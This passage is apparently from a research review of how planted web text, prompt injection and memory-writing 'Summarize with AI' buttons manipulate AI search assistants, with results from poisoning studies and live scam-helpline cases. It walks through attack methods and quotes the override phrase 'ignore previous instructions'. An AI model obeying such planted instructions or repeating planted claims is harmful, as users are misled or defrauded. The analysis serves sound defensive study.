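The instructions made the largest difference. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini then followed the false sentence only 6 to 12 per cent of the time, while the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 51 and 71 per cent of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. The three commercial models could therefore use their stored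 knowledge, but by default they deferred to the document.

That default is useful because people search for things a model's training cannot contain, such as room prices and new restaurants, and an assistant that relied only on its stored knowledge would get them wrong. For a small hotel or a local tour operator, the model may have little stored knowledge to check a claim against.

The near-total agreement in this experiment probably overstates how often models would accept a false claim from a web page. The false sentence was in the user's message, with nothing to show that a stranger had written it, so a model might have taken it as the user's own premise. The models also saw no competing page. Most of the questions were about creative works such as films and books, and the study is a single-author preprint.

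*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that a fact's changeability predicted models' resistance to persuasion better than its popularity did. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in a set of mostly stable facts, using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a rough measure of change. If the earlier result holds for current models, they are harder to persuade about changing facts, which are the ones people most need to search for.

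### When sources contradict each other

In a real search, a planted claim usually competes with other pages. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* using disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They collected paragraphs from the web that supported "yes" or "no", gave a model one of each, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model agreed with it.

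They then edited paragraphs to see what raised the win rate. Adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone had little effect or made the text less convincing. Making the text more obviously relevant worked much better, even when the edit was only an opening line naming the question it addressed. SIREN's invented questions and answers have the same advantage because they closely match what the user asked.

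The study tested Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all long since replaced. When the researchers compared unedited paragraphs, they found no link between relevance and win rate in GPT-4. The paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little chance to judge who had published them, and the study can't show whether they would have preferred a health agency to a blog.

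In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on what they remembered about a particular newspaper. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

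Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two social media users each had a table contradicting the government's, all 13 models shifted toward the users' version, by an average of about 34 percentage points. They were responding mainly to the number of copies, although agreement between two people might have justified the shift. The shift was still about 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice, but only about 6 points when a single table carried both users' names and no text was repeated.

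Instructing the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened this effect but usually did not restore the original order of preference. Combining such an instruction with extra training worked better, reducing the effect by up to 79.2 per cent in the one small model that Schuster and colleagues trained. The tests made the models choose between fixed answers, did not let them write out their reasoning, and included none of the leading commercial models. The tests also used only correct source labels, whereas a promoter can call a page an official city guide.

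Medical research suggests that models respond to the appearance of authority. A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false medical information misled the models more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that most of the fallacious arguments the researchers added to the false information made models less likely to accept it, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. Discharge notes also differ from social media posts in vocabulary and format, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from authority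 alone.

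## How much of the context an attacker needs to control

To mislead users with planted text, an attacker first needs write access to a page that an assistant might use. The assistant's search then has to return that page, with the planted words in the part the model receives (exposure). Finally, the words have to change the model's answer (uptake). Caville and colleagues gave their edited pages directly to the model, so their success rates measure only uptake.

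### Access, exposure and uptake

Early research on planted text mostly assumed that attackers had write access. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study by Wei Zou and colleagues, showed that a few malicious passages in a system's document collection could make it give an attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that outsiders often cannot write to a private or curated collection. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but experiments there usually fixed the search results in advance and so assumed that the model would see the attacker's page.

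The three Cornell Tech researchers tried to avoid both assumptions. Their attack, WARP, adds a little text to a page that already appears in search results and that the public can write to, such as a thread on the discussion site Reddit. They tested it on deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. The planted text promoted brands that did not exist, and the researchers counted the reports that named them. No report did so unless the planted text had reached the agent, which gives a simple identity:

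P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure)

For an agent called Co-STORM, the search returned the altered page in 60.6 per cent of runs, and 50.6 per cent of the reports from those runs named the brand. The overall rate was therefore 30.7 per cent (0.606 × 0.506). Since the brand is invented and never appears without the planted text, that text accounts for the whole rate. A more persuasive claim could raise the share of reports that name the brand, but even one that worked every time would raise the overall rate only to 60.6 per cent.

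The equation has no term for write access because the attacker already had it in the experiment. On a real site, the result also depends on whether the planted text stays up until a search engine indexes it. If moderators removed half of such comments before then, Co-STORM's 30.7 per cent would fall to about 15 per cent.

### Thirteen words on one public page

The experiment used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, cryptocurrencies and cancelling an internet contract. Most were rewordings of a few starting questions, so the researchers could see whether the same pages came up when users phrased a request differently. They deliberately favoured topics where people rely on community advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results do not represent web searches in general.

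Three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google results, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The researchers first ran every question without interference. For each system and topic, they then chose the page of user-generated content (text that the public can add to a site) that the system had retrieved most often. In the attack runs, a program intercepted the search results, leaving the live web unchanged. If the chosen page was among the results, the program added about 13 words to its snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. Otherwise, the system received the results unaltered.

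The researchers also tried altering three pages, and altering every page they found in one section of a forum. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| Co-STORM | Forum section | 66.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| STORM | One | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
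| STORM | Three | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| STORM | Forum section | 90.3 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| OmniThink | Forum section | 86.4 | 23.1 | 20.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38 to 51 per cent for a single page, but this is how often the planted content was mentioned when the agents had been exposed to it. The overall rate was 22 to 37 per cent. With one page altered, the planted words typically made up only 0.1 per cent of what the agents received in Co-STORM, 0.6 per cent in STORM and 3.1 per cent in OmniThink.

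The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM copies every snippet into its working notes, and it cited the altered page every time it retrieved that page. OmniThink keeps only the three extracts that best match each section of its report, so it can retrieve planted text and then discard it. Altering a whole forum section exposed OmniThink to the text far more often than altering one page did, yet slightly fewer of its reports named the brand.

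The attack's success also depended on the topic. After exposure, Co-STORM named the invented brunch restaurant in 89 per cent of its reports and the invented cryptocurrency in 30 per cent. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that an unknown local business is less conspicuous than an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page, perhaps because health authorities' pages dominate those results. Many topics had only 11 questions, so their percentages are rough.

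A separate test varied the length of the planted text on one topic, cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. With about 8 words, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but named the invented cancellation service in only 15 per cent of those reports. The rate was 72 per cent with about 13 words and 100 per cent with about 21. In the main experiment, however, the same agent, topic and approximate length had given 41 per cent, which suggests that small changes in wording, or chance, can matter about as much as a few extra words.

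### Many searches, the same few pages

Running many searches may not make an agent much harder to mislead, because the searches all concern the same subject and a search engine tends to rank the same popular threads highly for each of them. STORM retrieved about 28 different pages per question, Co-STORM about 12 and OmniThink about 6, yet for every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can therefore choose a page to plant text in without knowing how a user will phrase the question or which searches the agent will run.

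Extra searches also give a planted page more chances to appear. If each search returns the page with probability r, and the searches are independent, the probability that at least one of n searches returns it is:

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a page comes up in one search in ten, an agent that runs nine independent searches has a 61 per cent chance of retrieving it. Real searches on one subject overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. STORM retrieved the most pages and also had the highest exposure, which fits this pattern, though the agents differ in other ways.

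The same edit can reach more than one system. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring user-generated pages in common, so a promoter who studied one agent's sources would often have chosen a page that the other also used.

### Full threads and supplement questions

More searches could still help if the additional text diluted the planted claim. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested dilution by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, instead of snippets. They added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, where an agent that cuts long pages short was least likely to read them. (The abstract describes this as an attack on an entire Reddit community, but the test altered three pages.)

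The planted text now made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of the words the agents retrieved. When the agents retrieved it, Co-STORM named the brand in 52.5 per cent of reports, STORM in 40.6 per cent and OmniThink in 29.7 per cent. These rates are 9 to 12 percentage points lower than when the researchers altered three snippets. The planted message was also longer this time, which may have offset some of the dilution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrounding text. Across all reports, including those where the agents did not retrieve the planted text, 18 to 31 per cent named the brand.

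The last experiment concerned a subject where a false recommendation could injure someone. The researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements and similar substances, all concerning compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. Co-STORM answered them from snippets, and the planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. The text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5 per cent of the 460), and 46 of the resulting reports (10 per cent of the 460) named the compound.

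The paper describes these 46 reports as recommendations, but the test only checked whether the name appeared. In the paper's printed example, the report states that some users had switched to the compound for better results. A reader might well take that as a reason to try it, though it is weaker than direct advice. The overall rate was lower than before mainly because exposure was much lower. The questions covered more varied subjects, so fewer of them led to the same page. Among exposed reports, 46.5 per cent named the compound, close to Co-STORM's 50.6 per cent in the main experiment.

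### What the simulation leaves open

WARP's exposure figures depend on advantages that a real attacker would not have. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, while an outsider would have to guess those searches using an ordinary search engine. The program also placed the planted words directly in the snippet, whereas a real search engine selects which 25 words to show and might leave out a new comment. The researchers did not measure how long such comments survive moderation or how search results change over time.

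The researchers could not attack commercial systems without posting false text publicly, which they considered unethical, but they examined the sources that two of these systems cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, and many of these pages recurred across related questions. Only 3 of the 748 citations in OpenAI's Deep Research were to user-generated pages. A system may read pages that it does not cite, so the low OpenAI figure does not rule out planted comments reaching it.

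### Uptake in newer models

GPT-4o-mini was already an old model by the time of these tests, and newer ones vary widely. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Its experiment, SearchGEO, took stored Google results and replaced the first one or the first three with pages promoting a chosen product or service. The models therefore always received the planted pages, and the experiment measured how often they then recommended the product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8 per cent of attacked cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4 per cent. The average was 13.4 per cent.

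These rates are lower than WARP's mention rates given exposure, but a recommendation is a stricter test than a mention. When the most elaborate attack failed to win a recommendation, 15 per cent of answers still shifted noticeably towards the attacker's aim, as scored by a model.

The type of planted text made a large difference. Instructions hidden in a page worked in 0.3 per cent of cases on average. A page from an invented institution worked in 14.2 per cent, three seemingly independent pages that agreed in 24.8 per cent, and three pages that cited one another in 37.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of agreeing pages in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. One page succeeded 39 per cent of the time, two 55 per cent and three 77 per cent, but extra copies of a single source did not raise the success rate.

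An attacker would therefore gain more with this model by appearing to be several people than by writing more text. But repetition alone had a strong effect in Schuster and colleagues' table experiment, perhaps because that experiment used smaller open models or made the models choose between fixed answers.

A model that resists planted text on one subject can also accept it on another. Chen and colleagues asked about "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages praising one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never recommended the planted products, accepted the false add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it, but in a related set of questions with no planted text, it dismissed a genuine add-on platform or its skills in 8 of 10 cases, so some of its caution led to wrong answers.

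*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) divides uptake into steps: whether an agent adopts a false claim, checks it, endorses it in the answer or recovers from the mistake. The ten agents tested got worse at recognising false evidence as it became more plausible and more sources supported it. Warnings in the prompt made them check more, but agents that had already adopted a claim rarely dropped it after checking.

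### Planted text lost before the model reads it

SearchGEO placed its pages at the top of the results, and WARP added its text only after the search had ranked the original page. In practice, editing a page can lower its ranking so that the model never sees the edit. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a product search built from Amazon data. A search step found ten products, and Qwen3-8B reordered them and kept the best five. The same model then recommended three of those five. The researchers altered the description of a product that normally ranked last of the ten, rebuilt the search index and ran the process again.

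One of the seven attacks tested gives the model a fixed instruction to favour the product. Two come from CORE, a method that Haibo Jin and colleagues describe in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). CORE adds text to a product's description, asks a model to rank the products, and revises the text according to the result. The text imitates a customer's review in one version and a shopper's reasoning in the other. A fourth attack, TAP, uses a language model to refine its prompts in a branching search. The remaining three use the model's internal calculations to search for strings of tokens.

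The table shows percentages averaged over two kinds of search. For the last column, the researchers made sure the altered product was among the ten.

| Attack | Among the ten found | Among the five kept | Recommended | Recommended, place guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE, review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE, reasoning | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
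| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| Token strings (average of three) | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

About a fifth of the altered products failed to reach the ten retrieved products. The fixed order lost the most, because its wording was unrelated to the shopper's search and made the description a poorer match. CORE's reasoning text repeated the shopper's query, so the description ranked higher and the attack did better in the full process than with a guaranteed place. The token strings almost never worked, even when the researchers guaranteed them a place, so retrieval was not the main reason they failed.

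In this system, getting a product onto the shortlist of five mattered more than persuading the model at the final step, and it accounted for most of the difference between the fixed order and CORE's reasoning text. Once a product was on the shortlist, the model recommended it 72 per cent of the time with the fixed order (14.8 ÷ 20.5) and 79 per cent with the reasoning text. Choosing three of the five at random would give 60 per cent.

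Retrieval therefore seems to filter out crude instructions better than it filters out text that resembles a useful answer. Yin and colleagues tested only product searches on one small model, and the products had no ratings or sales figures that might have counted against a planted description. CORE's procedure starts with the product already in the model's list, so it doesn't measure exposure. Neither CORE nor SearchGEO shows how often text planted on the live web would change a commercial assistant's answers.

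### When several parties compete

These experiments also involve only one manipulator at a time, although a successful technique would soon attract imitators. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied competition among publishers who rewrite their pages to appeal to language models, for example by adding statistics or a summary at the top. Such rewriting is legitimate promotion, and the study excluded malicious text. It covered more than 1,900 questions and measured how much earlier a model cited a page after the rewrite.

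Most rewrites did little even without competition. For retail products, the best rewrite moved a page up by an average of 0.36 places with GPT-4o-mini, while putting the original page first in the model's context moved it up by 2.77. None of the rewrites helped significantly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models are now old. But in SearchGEO, moving the planted pages up or down the results made no significant difference to whether Gemini 3 Flash recommended their product. How much position matters may therefore depend on the model or on what the researchers count as success.

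Puerto and colleagues then let more of the competing pages adopt the best rewrites. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when every page adopted them. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because when ten pages share ten places, the average place is always 5.5 and one page can rise only if another falls.

Competition of this kind would limit what each promoter earns from planted text, but it would not make the answer more accurate. If all ten hotels in a city planted false praise, perhaps none would gain an advantage, and the traveller would be choosing from ten false descriptions. Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues described this result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to attack even though all would do better if nobody did.

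## What has been observed on the live web

Businesses have already begun to compete for favourable answers from real assistants. Evidence from the live web can show that someone planted text, that an assistant changed its answer because of it, or that a person believed the answer and was harmed. Most published figures count planted text, so they measure attempts and not how often those attempts changed an answer or harmed someone.

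### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant notes in the memories of their visitors' assistants. The technique takes five steps:

1. The company puts a link behind the button. The link opens an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and its address contains a prompt that the company has written.
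2. The visitor clicks, and the prompt appears in the box where the visitor would normally type.
3. The assistant runs the prompt, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant has a memory and complies, it saves a note.
5. In later conversations the system adds the note to the context, where it looks like one of the user's own preferences.

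Training a model to distrust web pages gives little protection here, because the instruction arrives in the user's message, as the hidden text did in Lee and colleagues' medical experiment. A visitor could read the prompt in the link's address before clicking, but few people inspect the address behind a button.

Microsoft researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies (the post's opening summary gives "over 50", in 14 industries). The companies included health services, financial blogs and a security vendor, and Microsoft describes all of them as real businesses, not scammers. Most of the prompts instructed the assistant to remember the company as a good source. The most aggressive included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to save. Microsoft traced the practice to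 freely available tools, including a software package called CiteMET, whose promoters offer to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

All 50 are attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It demonstrated the technique with a fictional website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. But it found that success varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. The post's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted note is hypothetical.

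The count also doesn't reliably measure how common these buttons are. It would miss a button on a website if nobody had emailed the link, and it doesn't show how many inboxes each of the 50 prompts reached.

### Directives on public pages

Surveys of the web have found more cases, though most have little to do with misleading readers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

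Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine injections, found on 9,676 pages (about 8 in every million) and 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. The table sorts them by aim. Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
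| Disrupt the system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Override, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise this product or cite this page |
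| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system's instructions |

Only the 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation, about a tenth of the total, clearly resemble what Hotel B's promoter wants. They include 1,040 promotions of a product or other content, 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to favour a job candidate. Another 542 were demands that the model cite a particular source, all from two hosts. The disruptive injections could also ruin an answer, but a traveller who asked about hotels and got a page of random numbers is unlikely to be misled.

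Site operators placed 80.6 per cent of the injections found in Common Crawl. People who posted job advertisements or listings on someone else's platform placed 17.6 per cent, and users who wrote comments and similar posts placed 1.8 per cent, or 220 injections. The route that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated, a short addition to a popular public thread, is therefore rare in this survey. But a search for injection phrases would miss a comment that only praises a brand.

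Human visitors could not see about 87 per cent of the injections. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. An assistant that receives only the page's text would never read the injections in the headers.

Many of the injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection. Even an injection that seldom works has many chances to succeed over a year.

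To measure how often the injections work, the researchers took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, from plain text to the server's raw response, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small open models given plain text complied most often, in 8 per cent of runs, while commercial models of undisclosed size complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

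These rates partly reflect cases in which the model never read the instruction. About a quarter of the runs on raw responses ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model, and an instruction placed in a header would not appear in the plain-text version. Still, the test shows that text already on the web can change a model's output. It doesn't show that any member of the public received a changed answer, and most of the instructions weren't meant to bias a recommendation.

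Google's threat researchers scanned several editions of the same archive. They searched for known phrases, had a Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in their "malicious" category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32 per cent. Google classed attempts to make assistants favour a business as search engine optimisation and gave no trend for them, so the 32 per cent doesn't measure growth in misleading recommendations.

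Google also gave no absolute counts, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Part of it could also reflect a larger edition of the archive, since editions range between two and three billion pages. One of Google's examples was an elaborate promotional instruction, apparently generated by an automated marketing tool. Others were benign, such as an instruction from a site's author to add useful context to any summary. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

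Google and Khodayari et al. both searched for phrases that give orders to a model, so their surveys miss false claims that contain no such phrase, such as a made-up editors' list. These may be the kind of planted text that works best. In the SIREN experiments, visible claims of this sort reached first place far more often than visible directives did. Counting them would be much harder, because a false claim about a hotel looks like any other sentence about a hotel until someone checks it.

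### An invented title and a propaganda network

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested a plain claim by publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He had made up the ranking, but within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it.

The commercial products changed their answers, and the cause is unusually clear because the title did not exist until he wrote about it. The test also required a live search to find the page, a stage that most laboratory studies skip. But his article had no competition, since nobody else had written about journalists' hot-dog records. Someone promoting Hotel B would have to compete with booking sites, guidebooks and thousands of guests. The test shows how easily a planted page can settle a question that no other page answers, but it is much weaker evidence about subjects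 that many pages cover.

The evidence on the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, is harder to interpret. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers the network an example of hostile actors manipulating chatbots, according to Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran*. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. When the German broadcaster NDR ran 30 queries, only 2 produced a citation of the network.

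The two results can both be correct. NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network was already known to have spread, so its figure measures how chatbots handled those stories and doesn't show how often ordinary questions lead to them. A chatbot could also have picked up the same story from another site. NDR counted citations, which would miss a claim that a chatbot repeated without naming its source. NDR's sample was also only 30 queries. If they were a random sample of a larger set, 2 citations would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 22 per cent.

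NewsGuard's figure is evidence that chatbots repeat falsehoods that the network also publishes, and NDR's is evidence that the network's pages sometimes reach chatbots. Neither figure compares answers produced with and without those pages, so it remains unknown how much the network changes chatbots' answers.

### False support numbers

Wrong telephone numbers are easier to confirm, because anyone can check an assistant's answer against the company's website. Scammers published fake helplines to trick people using search engines long before chatbots existed, and assistants can now draw their answers from the same pages.

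In December 2025 the security company Aurascape (2025) reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign to get assistants to present scam numbers as official airline helplines. The attackers planted the numbers on hacked government and university sites, on popular blogs and on YouTube, without using prompt injection. Gizmodo reports that such numbers appeared in products including Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

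In September 2026, another security company, Vigilance Security, described a campaign called Dark Sourcery. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the attackers spread false contact details through posts, PDFs, reviews and imitation support pages. Ariel Simon, Vigilance Security's vice-president of research, said the attackers combined sites that look authoritative, such as those of universities, with forums and social networks. Agreement between apparently independent pages worked well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the approach is plausible.

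The campaign's best-known figure is 374, the number of brands under active attack according to the researchers' detection system. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* lists Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase among them, and reports thousands of new posts a day. ilSoftware.it points out that the 374 is the security firm's own count, not an independent census. The figure also covers only targeting, so it doesn't show how many of those brands had a false phone number given out by an assistant, or how often.

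The researchers reported false answers to Google and OpenAI. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary between queries. The researchers objected that they had supplied documented examples. A saved answer proves that the assistant gave the false number once, and variation between runs is no reason to dismiss it. An assistant that gives a scammer's number in 5 of 100 runs will usually pass a single check but still misdirect many callers. Repeating the question a hundred times and publishing the count would have been more useful to both sides.

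Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers rang some of the numbers and reached scammers, who offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account. The conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes describes call centres that offer to carry out the task but charge far more than the official price, so some victims may never realise that they reached the wrong company. The number of victims is unknown, according to Kurir.

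A few cases have become public. Jacobs reports in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, tried to book a cruise shuttle by calling a number from Google's AI Overviews. The number was a scammer's, and within 24 hours he found fraudulent charges on his credit card. It isn't clear whether the scammer wrote the page with the number for AI summaries or for people using ordinary search.

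Other cases that look similar have different causes. Tech Edition (2025) mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than US$3,000 after searching Google for the call centre of Swiggy, a food delivery company with no official helpline. He may have taken the number from an ordinary search result. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious Facebook support number through Google and then asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot said it was. Willison attributes the reply to hallucination, meaning that the model made it up, so planted text may have played no part. A count of people who lost money after consulting an AI system would include both Rivlin and this man, but filtering planted pages could have helped only Rivlin.

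### From attempts to confirmed harm

Some evidence suggests that planted text rarely hurts anyone. Thousands of injections have been recorded, but only a handful of victims have been named. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to disrupt or restrict automated systems, and models seldom followed them. The prompts that Microsoft found may have saved few notes, and assistants may have ignored many of those.

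The victims who have come forward are mostly people who could see that they had lost money. A fraudulent charge usually produces evidence within days. A traveller who books Hotel B because of a planted review still gets a room, perhaps a decent one, and never learns that Hotel A would have been better, so they don't file a complaint. Biased recommendations could therefore be common without producing any confirmed cases.

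The missing figures matter because their effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people see a button that plants a note. If 1 per cent click, half of their assistants save the note, a tenth of those users later ask a relevant question, and the note changes the answer for a fifth of them, 10 people receive a changed answer. If each of the four rates is doubled, 160 people do. Microsoft's count of 50 prompts does not indicate which result is more realistic.

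Some of the real figures would not be hard to collect. Microsoft's post includes a database search that organisations using its Safe Links service can run to list employees' clicks on suspicious links to assistants. If those employees checked their saved memories, the organisation would know how many clicks had left a note. Asking the assistant the same question with and without the note would show whether the note changes its recommendations. The companies that run the assistants could do this on a larger scale, since they hold the memories and the conversations.

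To show that text planted on a web page caused a false answer, investigators need to know what the assistant read as well as what it answered, so that they can remove the planted passage and repeat the question. Caville and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's or Google's search tools. Outsiders can therefore document false answers from those products but have difficulty establishing their cause.

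Fraud cases need better records from the start, because planted text may be gone before anyone looks for it. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in HTML elements were no longer there. Banks and consumer agencies could ask victims where they found the false number and keep a dated copy of the AI answer with its citations. If a cited page contained that number, investigators could find out who added it and how long it had been there.

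The effect of biased recommendations is harder to measure, because the people affected have nothing to report. A company that runs an assistant could remove known planted promotional text from a random half of relevant searches and compare what the two groups of users choose. This would measure the effect on real decisions without planting anything new, but only for text the company had already found. The same test would be indefensible for scam phone numbers, which the company should remove for everyone.

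## Whether readers notice a manipulated answer

A traveller who noticed that a recommendation was biased could ignore or report it. But an assistant's answer shows fewer signs of bias than the page it draws on.

### What the answer leaves out

Most readers will discount the claim that Hotel B is the finest in the city when they see it on Hotel B's website, under the hotel's logo and beside a booking button. An assistant may repeat the claim in the same tone it uses for museum opening hours. Readers then don't see who wrote the claim, where it appeared or the signs of self-interest unless the assistant mentions them.

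An answer can also hide disagreement between sources, because it presents a single view even when the hotel pages are split. Short answers leave little room to attribute each claim. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analysed searches from March 2025, the median AI summary was 67 words long, and 88 per cent of the summaries cited at least three sources. A link at least lets readers find the original page. When a claim enters a model's training data instead, there is no citation to follow, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) points out.

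Some readers assume a chatbot's answer is neutral because it comes in a single voice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour. One participant, who reported knowing little about AI, regarded a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact". A few others noticed something odd but doubted their own judgement.

A reader who doesn't already know the truth would usually have to suspect the answer, open the cited source and judge that source correctly. The chance of catching a planted claim by this route is:

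P(caught) = P(suspect) × P(open, given suspicion) × P(judge correctly, given opening)

If each of the three probabilities were one half, readers would catch one planted claim in eight. No single study provides all three. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured whether people relied on an AI system's output, while few directly measured suspicion or checking.

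### Suspecting the answer

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, simple physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In half the conditions the answer contained a substantial error, such as telling the user to water the plant every day or giving a starting dose five times too high.

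Participants rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63 on a five-point scale of accuracy. By a rough calculation from the reported effect size, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Participants rated medical answers lower overall, but they were not clearly better at spotting medical errors such as a dangerous dose. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic. However, participants had not asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake.

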